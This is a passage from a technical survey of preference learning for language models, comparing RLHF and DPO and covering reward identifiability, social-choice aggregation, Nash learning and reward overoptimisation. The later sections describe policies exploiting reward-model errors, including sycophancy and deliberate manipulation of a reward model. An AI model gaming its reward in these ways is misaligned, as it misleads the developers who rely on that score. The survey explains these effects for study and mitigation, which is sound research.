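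Swamy and colleagues suggest that checking an answer is often simpler to learn than producing one, a difference they call a generation–verification gap. In their maze example, a model can learn to recognise a good run from a few examples that reach the exit without passing through walls. To learn the route directly, it would need data on which way to turn at every junction. A reward model can therefore find a simple rule that fits the comparisons, and RL then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rules, while DPO has to search among all policies. In principle DPO could find the same policy, but it would need more data.

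Several findings fit this account. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, so judging summaries seems relatively simple. Using new prompts to nearly triple the online data hardly helped, which is evidence against the idea that RL's advantage comes merely from extra training examples.

If the account is right, the advantage should also vanish when checking is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. When summaries were two words long, online training improved the win rate by about 1 percentage point. In the other case, the reward was word overlap with a hidden reference summary, so a judge would need to know the reference and could then copy it. Online training gave no improvement there. Two-word summaries may leave little to improve in any case, but in the overlap test more offline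 training still raised the score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve. This is good evidence for one task and one family of models, and the researchers say they cannot fully exclude the other explanations.

### When each method should win

In practice, the reward model and the policy rarely have the same capacity. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, presented at a major machine-learning conference in 2026, work out what follows with unlimited data:

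| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either may win |

If the policy model is too weak but the reward model isn't, RLHF can still learn the true reward and then find the best policy the model can represent. DPO picks the policy whose implicit reward best predicts people's choices, which may be a worse policy. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which fresh samples don't fix this. If only the reward model is too weak, RLHF optimises a faulty target, while DPO avoids this problem. InstructGPT, whose reward model was far smaller than its largest policy, might have been such a case. When both models are too weak but equally expressive, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

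With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage over DPO even when both models are expressive enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task where the true reward depends on only k of an answer's d features. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, while a reward model fitted to use few features has an error of about k · log(d)/n. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, k · log(d) is about 92, so DPO would need roughly 100 times as many comparisons, ignoring constant factors. This result is a mathematical counterpart to the argument of Swamy and colleagues, though real tasks may not be so sparse.

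At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in April 2026, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee presented another analysis of DPO with a policy too limited to express the true reward. According to the abstract in ICLR's *Oral Session 5C Reinforcement learning II*, DPO can then reverse the order of people's preferences or lower the policy's reward, and the result depends heavily on which pairs people compared. Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds extra variables to the loss to move its solution toward that of RLHF without running RL.

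### What the base model can already write

Sampling from the policy helps only if good answers turn up in the samples. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure how well the base model covers good answers with a coverage coefficient, the largest value of π\*(y | x)/π₀(y | x), where π\* is the optimal policy and π₀ is the base model. It is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the base model to get a very good one. If the optimal policy would almost always write a certain proof and the base model writes it once in a million attempts, the coefficient is about a million.

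PPO and online DPO explore passively, sampling from the current policy without seeking out new answers. Foster and colleagues cite a proof that online DPO may need as many scored answers as the coverage coefficient. Methods that reward novelty can work with far fewer, but nobody knows how to run them efficiently. Foster and colleagues also prove that in their worst case, where a single hidden answer earns a high reward, any algorithm that learns about the model by sampling from it must draw a number of samples on the order of the coefficient, unless it has a large share of all possible answers scored.

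With a weak base model, their algorithm, SpannerSampling, requires more computation but not necessarily more human judgements. It draws many answers from the base model but requests a score only when a pair differs enough from those already scored. The theorems cover a simplified model in which training adjusts only the last layer, so they indicate how the required computation and feedback grow but don't predict how much a real training run would need.

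Exploring step by step can take much less computation. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will write the whole solution about once in a million attempts. A model that always gets it right is therefore about a million times as likely to write the whole solution, but only twice as likely to get each step right. Foster and colleagues show that, with an additional assumption about the optimal policy, an algorithm can return to partial answers and try different continuations, with a running time that depends on the smaller, per-step ratio.

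### Conversations and tools

For a single reply, treating the whole answer as one action does no harm because, as Song and colleagues point out, the state is only the text so far, and adding a token changes it in a completely predictable way. In a conversation, the next state also depends on what the user writes, which the agent doesn't choose. The same is true of what a program returns when the agent uses tools.

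This breaks the cancellation on which DPO depends. Let V(s) be the highest penalised reward that the agent can expect from state s onward. Over a whole episode, the optimal policy satisfies

β · (sum over turns of log π\*/π₀) = total reward − V(start) − luck,

where luck is the sum, over turns, of V at the state that occurred minus its average over the states that could have occurred. For a single reply, luck is zero, and V(start) cancels just as Z(x) did. Two conversations that begin with the same prompt can differ in luck, so that term remains. Suppose an assistant asks the same kind of question in both, and one user replies precisely while the other replies vaguely. The first conversation will probably go better. DPO on whole conversations would then reinforce the wording of the first question, although the user made the difference.

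Fixed data is also a greater handicap in agentic tasks. The traditional argument for on-policy training is that a learner must practise recovering from its own mistakes, which someone else's data may not contain. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the benefit in ordinary text generation, where a model can't take back a word. But an agent that runs a faulty command sees the error message and can try something else. Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a larger advantage in long conversations and agentic tasks, because planning widens the gap in difficulty between checking an output and producing one.

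Multi-turn preference methods therefore try to judge a reply by what follows from it. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that trains the policy to predict how the later rewards of two alternative replies differ. Comparing continuations from the same point removes the effect of chance in earlier turns, but not in later ones. It also requires a person or simulated user to continue the conversation after each reply.

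Learning from comparisons over many steps need not be much harder than ordinary RL. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove this in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* by placing a program between the people and a standard RL algorithm. The program keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons so far. When the algorithm needs a reward for a run, the program checks whether these functions give roughly similar rewards. If they do, it returns their estimate. If they don't, people compare the run several times with a fixed baseline run. The program then estimates the run's reward from how often people prefer it to the baseline, and discards the functions that no longer fit.

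The RL algorithm then needs no more interaction with its environment than it would with the true reward. The number of human comparisons depends on how complex the reward is and how accurately the algorithm must estimate it, not on how long training lasts. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an analysis in which, under a particular model of how people give ratings, learning from numerical scores leaves a permanent error that learning from comparisons avoids.

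The proof assumes that people's choices follow from an underlying reward, and that the formula connecting the two is known. (Wang and colleagues treat preferences with no such reward separately, as a game between two policies.) The proof also requires people to be somewhat inconsistent, because only the frequency of their disagreements shows how far apart the outcomes are in value. In the earlier example, one action is worth 10 in 40 percent of cases and otherwise nothing, and another is always worth 1. People who never made a mistake would rank the three outcomes 10, 1, 0, but they would give the same ranking if the best outcome were worth only 1.1, in which case the safe action would be better.

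## Whether comparisons reveal what people want

A reward model has to infer what people value from what they choose. This can go wrong even if every rater knows what they want, because different reward functions can explain the same choices, and when raters disagree, a single score has to represent all of them.

### What unlimited comparisons would determine

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, unlimited comparisons between answers to one prompt would determine their scores up to an added constant. This constant doesn't affect the optimal policy, as the derivation of DPO shows.

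Comparisons leave more of the reward undetermined when tasks are longer. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what unlimited comparisons would reveal about a reward collected over many steps. If people could compare any two stretches of behaviour, however short, their choices would determine the reward for every step that can happen in the environment. If they compared only complete runs, reward could still shift between earlier and later steps in ways that cancel out over a run, but this wouldn't change the optimal policy. Neither kind of comparison reveals anything about steps that can't happen in training. A robot that learns its reward in a simulator may encounter such steps in the real world, and its reward for them could be anything.

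These results also depend on how people make mistakes, because the gap in value between two options can be inferred only from how often people choose the worse one. Suppose 94 percent of people choose A over B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's score is higher by log(0.94/0.06), or 2.75. But if people answer at random 10 percent of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017, they must choose A in 98.9 percent of their other answers, and the gap is 4.49. Both assumptions fit the choices between A and B equally well. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data are unlikely to match the assumed process perfectly.

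### Judging behaviour by regret

Most methods assume that people comparing two clips of behaviour tend to prefer the one with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this assumption seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds toward a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

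Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. If actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (total reward in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the return that an optimal agent could still get from a given state. The car heading for the wall starts in a good position and ends in a terrible one, so its regret is large. The car that escapes did the best it could, so its regret is zero. The probability of choosing a clip then follows the usual formula, with regret subtracted in place of total reward added.

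To test this, the researchers taught people to drive a delivery van around a grid, where reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. They then collected 1,812 preferences between short clips from 50 people who had understood the task. The regret model predicted these preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 percent for the choices people actually made, so even the regret model left much of their behaviour unexplained. With enough of this data, both models led to near-optimal driving, and with less data the regret model did so more often.

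The total-reward model also has a problem with tasks that can end early. Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the model's predictions about clips of equal length, but it can reverse the optimal behavior. An agent that loses 1 point per step hurries to the goal, while one that gains 1 point per step avoids it for as long as it can. Regret doesn't have this ambiguity, because changing which actions are optimal also changes the regret of each clip.

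However, calculating regret requires an estimate of optimal behaviour under a reward that is still being learned. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the total-reward model remains appealing because it is simpler. If people actually judge by regret, a developer who uses the total-reward model will mistake an action's advantage for its reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error.

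The choice of preference model makes no difference for single chatbot replies. Knox and colleagues show that the two models are equivalent for complete episodes that begin in the same state and have predictable transitions, as two answers to one prompt do. Their criticism therefore applies mainly to robots and to agents that act over many steps.

### How one score combines many people

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when people disagree, a reward model fitted to their comparisons in the standard way ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any option any score.

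Suppose 60 percent of people rank A over B over C, and 40 percent rank B over C over A. The options then have these win rates:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| **B** | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| **C** | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. But everyone prefers B to C, so B wins the most comparisons overall and the fitted reward ranks it first. With C's score set at 0, the best fit gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55. The reward model therefore predicts that people will prefer B to A 58 percent of the time, when they actually do so 40 percent of the time.

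*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives a short proof that an option with a higher total win rate must have a higher score. Where the loss is lowest, each option's predicted win rates must add up to its actual total. The predicted total for an option y is the sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over its rivals z, with σ as in the DPO loss, and this sum increases with r(y). The three scores can match the totals in the table even though they can't match every pair.

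Putting B first is not obviously a mistake, since B is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 40 percent. The same survey describes Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support, and a developer might want that. C's effect on the order of A and B is harder to defend. If C made up less than a fifth of the answers sampled for comparison, A would come first, although nobody had changed their mind. Raters could also change the result by lying. If more than a third of A's supporters falsely ranked C above B, A would win.

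*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more favourable result, that RLHF follows majority preferences if a single evaluator labels each pair. But one label can't show what most people would have chosen.

Because comparisons don't record how much people care, they can also work against a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Suppose this information makes a response worth 1 unit less to 80 percent of users and 10 units more to the other 20 percent. A response that includes it is worth 1.2 units more on average but loses 80 percent of comparisons. The researchers prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average value from comparisons alone. The standard fit does rank them correctly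 when the disagreement is only random error that affects every option in the same way. The researchers also point out that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be an advantage, since catering to the people with the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

### Axioms and average welfare

Social choice theorists, who study how groups combine individual preferences, judge voting rules by axioms, conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these axioms to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can express it. The standard fit fails this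 second axiom in the example above, where the majority ranking is A, B, C.

Borda count always satisfies Pareto optimality, but Ge and colleagues prove that the standard fit can violate it when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Their proof uses two features, which could be length and politeness. The majority likes both, but politeness much more, while the minority dislikes length and doesn't care about politeness. Everyone therefore prefers an answer that is slightly shorter and slightly more polite than another. But the weights that best fit all the comparisons can favour length so strongly that the longer, less polite answer gets the higher reward. Training a real reward model also adjusts the features, so the proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

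Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills a ranking from the top. Each place goes to the answer that beats the most others by majority, chosen from those the reward model can put there without overruling a unanimous preference. The rule doesn't require complete rankings, but a developer would have to estimate the majority view on every pair of answers. They stress that their results are theoretical. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) has since described a practical algorithm that violates the axioms less often than the standard linear fit. Extending it to nonlinear reward models and making it efficient for large numbers of answers are still open problems.

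Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility a training method can lose. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy the method produces. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses by a Bradley–Terry formula, in which a number k sets how closely choices follow utilities. When k is 5, a person picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 in 99.3 percent of comparisons.

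Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose that 2.5 percent of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. With k at 5, all comparisons come out almost exactly even, because a few people nearly always choose A and a great many lean very slightly against it. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can tell A from the other answers, although A is worth about 2.5 times as much on average. The general formula for this factor is

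(k/2) · (1 + e⁻ᵏ)/(1 − e⁻ᵏ).

RLHF and DPO have the same distortion, and both can lose more than this. With k at 5 and no limit on the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, RLHF's distortion is more than 2.5 but at most 6.4. With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in k. In the proof, people compare answers A and B almost entirely with a third answer, C, which the reference model hardly ever writes. A tiny group loves B, so B does slightly better than A against C and gets the higher score, even though A's average utility is far higher. The KL limit keeps the policy from moving to C, so the policy puts almost all its probability on B.

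This construction requires the compared answers to differ greatly from what the reference model writes. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether the loss can be as severe when the compared answers come from the reference model, so their result is a further argument for on-policy data. All these figures are worst-case ratios, and a large ratio can correspond to a small absolute loss. In the 2.5 percent example, the average utilities are only 0.025 and 0.01 on a scale that goes up to 1.

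### Distributions, personal rewards and hidden groups

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean m and a spread s, and the probability that people prefer A to B is

Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread indicates that people judge the answer differently, not that data are scarce.

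They tested this on a public data set in which half the labels record which answer was more helpful and half which was less harmful, without telling the models which was which. The answers explained 53 percent of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89 and 77 percent on the two halves separately, so the method detected the conflict. The researchers also used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1 percent of the time. A second distributional version, which spreads probability over a fixed set of scores, did so 32.1 percent of the time when it ranked answers by their average score, but 13.4 percent when it ranked them by a score near the bottom of each distribution. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2 percent, 2 points below the ordinary model's. Ranking by low scores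 bases the choice on the harshest judgements, which suits safety better than matters of taste.

Another option is to give each user a separate reward. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) describes a model that infers a user's hidden characteristics from that user's comparisons and adjusts the reward to fit. In its language-model experiments, each new user must first answer questions from a fixed survey. The researchers had to create artificial users because no large, realistic data set of diverse preferences existed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of answers that are equally good in general but differ in how well they meet one user's needs, and the best current models struggle with this test. Personal rewards can't settle disagreements about answers that affect other people, such as whether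 to help with a dangerous request.

If nobody recorded which person gave which label, a developer can look for a set of rewards that covers the hidden groups. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) starts with a random pool of candidate rewards and puts people's choices in random order. It keeps the candidates that agree with the first choice, then those that also agree with the second, and continues until one is left or the choices run out. Repeating this with different orders produces a varied set. Each survivor is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other candidate in the pool matches all the same choices plus at least one more. The method can't find a good reward outside the original pool, and someone still has to decide which of the resulting rewards to use for whom.

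### Nash learning

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, do away with the single score. Their preference model reads two answers together and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer one to the other. Training then looks for the policy π that does best against its toughest opponent π′:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π's answer is preferred to π′'s answer).

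The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Because the game is symmetric, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues use this fact to prove that Nash learning never loses more than the unavoidable factor, with or without a KL limit.

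In the example with A, B and C, the equilibrium policy always writes A, no matter how often C appears in the data. This follows the majority but gives 40 percent of people the answer they like least, so Nash learning doesn't protect minorities in general.

Munos and colleagues emphasise a different case, in which preferences form a cycle. Each of three answers beats a second by two to one and loses to the third by the same margin. No single score can represent these preferences, and the equilibrium policy produces each answer a third of the time. If one group of people is slightly smaller than the others, a policy that simply maximises a fitted reward will produce only one answer, and a tiny change in the population can switch it to another. A strong enough KL penalty removes this contrast, because nearly equal rewards then keep the policy close to the reference model.

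Cycles may be common. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under a standard model of how people rank answers, three or more labelers will almost certainly produce a cycle if there are enough answers. But a cycle among thousands of answers might involve only poor ones, so the theorem doesn't show how badly a single score misrepresents preferences in practice.

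Nash learning still uses RL. In Nash-MD, an algorithm from Munos and colleagues, the current policy writes one answer, and a mixture of that policy and the reference model writes another. The reward is the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer, with a KL penalty. In a summarisation test judged by a large language model, the best version beat an RLHF baseline 59.8 percent of the time. Munos and colleagues don't claim that this shows Nash learning is better, because the two methods relied on different learned models.

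Judging pairs also takes more computation than scoring answers one at a time. A reward model can rank 16 answers with 16 scores, but comparing every pair takes 120 judgments. Both algorithms in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) need this extra computation, which grows with the square of the number of answers.

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a policy against several opponents at once, usually its own earlier versions. With a 9-billion-parameter model, their method scored 52.3 percent on a benchmark of hard prompts, against 48.0 for the best earlier Nash method they tested and 45.6 for DPO. However, the training preferences came from a reward model, which gives each answer a single score and so can't produce cyclic preferences. The improvement therefore probably came from the variety of opponents, not from capturing preferences that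 a single reward would miss. In another version, three policies each learned from a different reward model, to imitate evaluators who disagree. These policies scored between 50.3 and 51.2 percent on the same benchmark, but the proof that training converges to an equilibrium doesn't cover this version. People supplied no preferences for either version.

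## How hard a learned reward can be optimised

A reward model learns from a limited number of human comparisons, so it would misjudge some answers even if those comparisons recorded exactly what people want. RL then exploits these errors, and quality eventually falls. Researchers have measured where this overoptimisation begins and tested several ways to delay it.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

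Researchers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it scores the answer people preferred higher than the other. Accuracy weights every pair equally, but optimisation concentrates on the answers with the highest scores.

Suppose a reward model correctly scores 99 percent of a policy's answers, all between 0 and 1, but gives a score of 5 to the other 1 percent, which are worthless. Only about 2 percent of random pairs include a worthless answer, so the model ranks about 98 percent of pairs correctly. But if the policy writes 300 answers to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score, the program will keep a worthless answer 95 percent of the time, because that is how often at least one of the 300 is worthless.

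Keeping the highest-scoring of n answers is called best-of-n sampling. It leaves the policy's weights alone but, like RL, exploits the reward model's errors.

### The gold-model experiment

Measuring overoptimisation with human raters would take a very large number of labels, because someone would have to judge the policy again at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They kept 10 percent of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each small model, using either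 best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d(α − βd);

RL: gain = d(α − β log d).

In both formulas, α describes the early improvement and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it later. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results with n up to 60,000.

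For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each distance corresponds to a number of samples. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for illustration, the formula gives:

| d | KL divergence | Samples per prompt | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 148 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

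The gain peaks at d = 2. By d = 4, the chosen answers are no better than the starting policy's ordinary ones, and beyond that they are worse.

The RL curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and then falls more gradually. RL needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it, so the same divergence reflects different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal scores from the small reward model, the results were more similar, and RL reached a somewhat higher peak.

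Larger reward models could withstand more optimisation. In the RL runs, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while α hardly changed. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, whereas training on the same ones four times made no difference.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not overoptimise sooner. This is mildly reassuring for developers who train large policies with small reward models, although the researchers tested only two policy sizes.

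The KL penalty in the standard objective limited how far the policy moved, but at any given KL divergence the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it. In these runs, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose the learned score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing an answer whose learned score is 2 points higher then raises the expected true reward by 1 point, and the other point is expected to be noise. Noise makes optimisation less efficient, but more optimisation still raises the expected true reward.

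Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, well past the point where people stop finding them useful. The researchers had seen such overlong answers in other experiments.

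### Limits of the synthetic experiment

The gold model can show how well a small model imitates its labels, but not whether those labels match what people want. If raters reward flattery, for example, a reward model trained on their choices may reward it too, and a sycophantic policy would look successful. The experiment leaves out this second source of overoptimisation.

The gold model and the small models also shared an architecture, so they may have made some of the same mistakes, which would not show up in the gold score. The gold model's labels were perfectly consistent, while people's are not. The policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues caution that their formulas may not hold for policies that can. The exact coefficients therefore matter less than the finding that the gold score rises and then falls.

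### What the learned reward shows during training

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic report that when they trained an assistant on real human comparisons, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The same relation holds in a simple model where the starting policy's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In that model, the highest average score a policy can reach at a given KL divergence is σ · √(2 · KL) above the starting average.

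The learned reward, however, does not show when the gold score has peaked. Gao and colleagues also saw the small models' scores keep growing, roughly linearly in d, while the gold score fell, so a developer who watched only the learned reward would see steady progress.

An independent measure is therefore needed. Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their data, then used one to train the policy and the other to evaluate it. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. The real gap may have been larger, because the two models were pretrained on the same data and could share errors.

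### How far a data set can take a policy

If more comparisons allow more optimisation, a developer needs to know how much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified setting in which true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward can't exceed

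σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The first term in the minimum is the limit set by the KL divergence, and the second is the limit set by the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of which are relevant to the prompt, and nothing is known about the rest. The policy can do no better than pick the best of the answers covered by the data, and the best of N normal draws is only about σ · √(2 log N) above average.

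Suppose p is 1 percent. With 100,000 comparisons, the data term is log 2,001, or 7.6, so the gain is at most 3.9σ, and a KL divergence above 7.6 doesn't raise this limit. With a million comparisons, the limit is 4.45σ, which is 14 percent higher.

To test the relation, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3 percent for a curve in √M and 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. But a curve in log M explained 99.0 percent, so these results are better evidence of steeply diminishing returns than of the exact formula. The researchers selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and didn't use human labels or train any policies by RL.

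### When the KL penalty gives no protection

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

For example, suppose the probability that a reference model's answer scores above t is 1/t³. One answer in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that writes such answers one time in a thousand raises its average reward by at least about 1 point, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. If it instead wrote answers scoring above a million one time in a million, the average would rise by at least as much, but the KL divergence would be only about 0.00003. By producing ever rarer answers, a policy can reach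 any average reward with almost no KL penalty. If those scores are errors, the answers need not be any better than the reference model's.

This doesn't work when the tail is light. If the probability of a score above t is e⁻ᵗ, raising the average by 1 point in this way requires a KL divergence of about 1, and aiming at higher scores doesn't reduce the divergence.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, though one plot was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. A policy that wrote this sequence 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02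 points. They could not search all possible sequences, and their theorem shows that the harmful policies exist but not that training would find them.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that optimisation is safe either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty improves the policy without limit. The gold-model experiment found the opposite, so they suspect that the reward model's errors in that experiment depended on true quality. Such errors can cause problems even if they are unbiased. If the reward model is noisy on mediocre answers but accurate on all others, the highest scores can go almost entirely to mediocre answers that it happened to overrate.

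A developer can rule out heavy tails by bounding the reward, but the bound may introduce its own error. For example, a stock-trading agent would have no incentive to keep a loss from growing once the loss reached the bound.

### Why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

RL improves a policy using differences between the scores of its answers. If a reward model gives all the answers nearly the same score, the policy has almost nothing to learn from, even if the model ranks them perfectly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to improve a policy by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to v^(−1/3), where v is the variance of the reward across the policy's answers. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time 10 times as long.

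In their main experiment, an existing reward model served as the true reward. The researchers trained five reward models on its labels, using different mixtures of answers from the policy and answers from a public data set. They also made a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together. Because multiplying every reward by a constant also changes the variance, they first put all the rewards on a common scale. Four of the seven rewards compare as follows:

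| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the data set's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from the data set's answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, a learned reward worked better than the true one. With longer training, the policies trained on learned rewards stopped improving sooner, and their true reward could fall. Speed at the start matters in practice because developers often stop RLHF early.

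After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the data set's answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the researchers' deliberate inclusion of a perfectly accurate reward with low variance, and they don't claim that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. Reward models that were accurate on the data set's answers but not on the policy's own tended to cause overoptimisation. For best-of-n sampling, only the ranking matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

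### DPO overoptimises too

The implicit reward in DPO can also be wrong about answers outside the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines DPO and similar methods on models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. The policies' win rates, judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew.

The RL formula from the gold-model experiment, d(α − β log d), fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the RL formula, so the data are not enough to choose between the two. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

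### Ensembles

It is harder for a policy to exploit several reward models at once if they make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of five reward models, usually combining their scores by taking the mean or median. In one kind of ensemble, the models came from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning; in the other, each had its own pretraining run.

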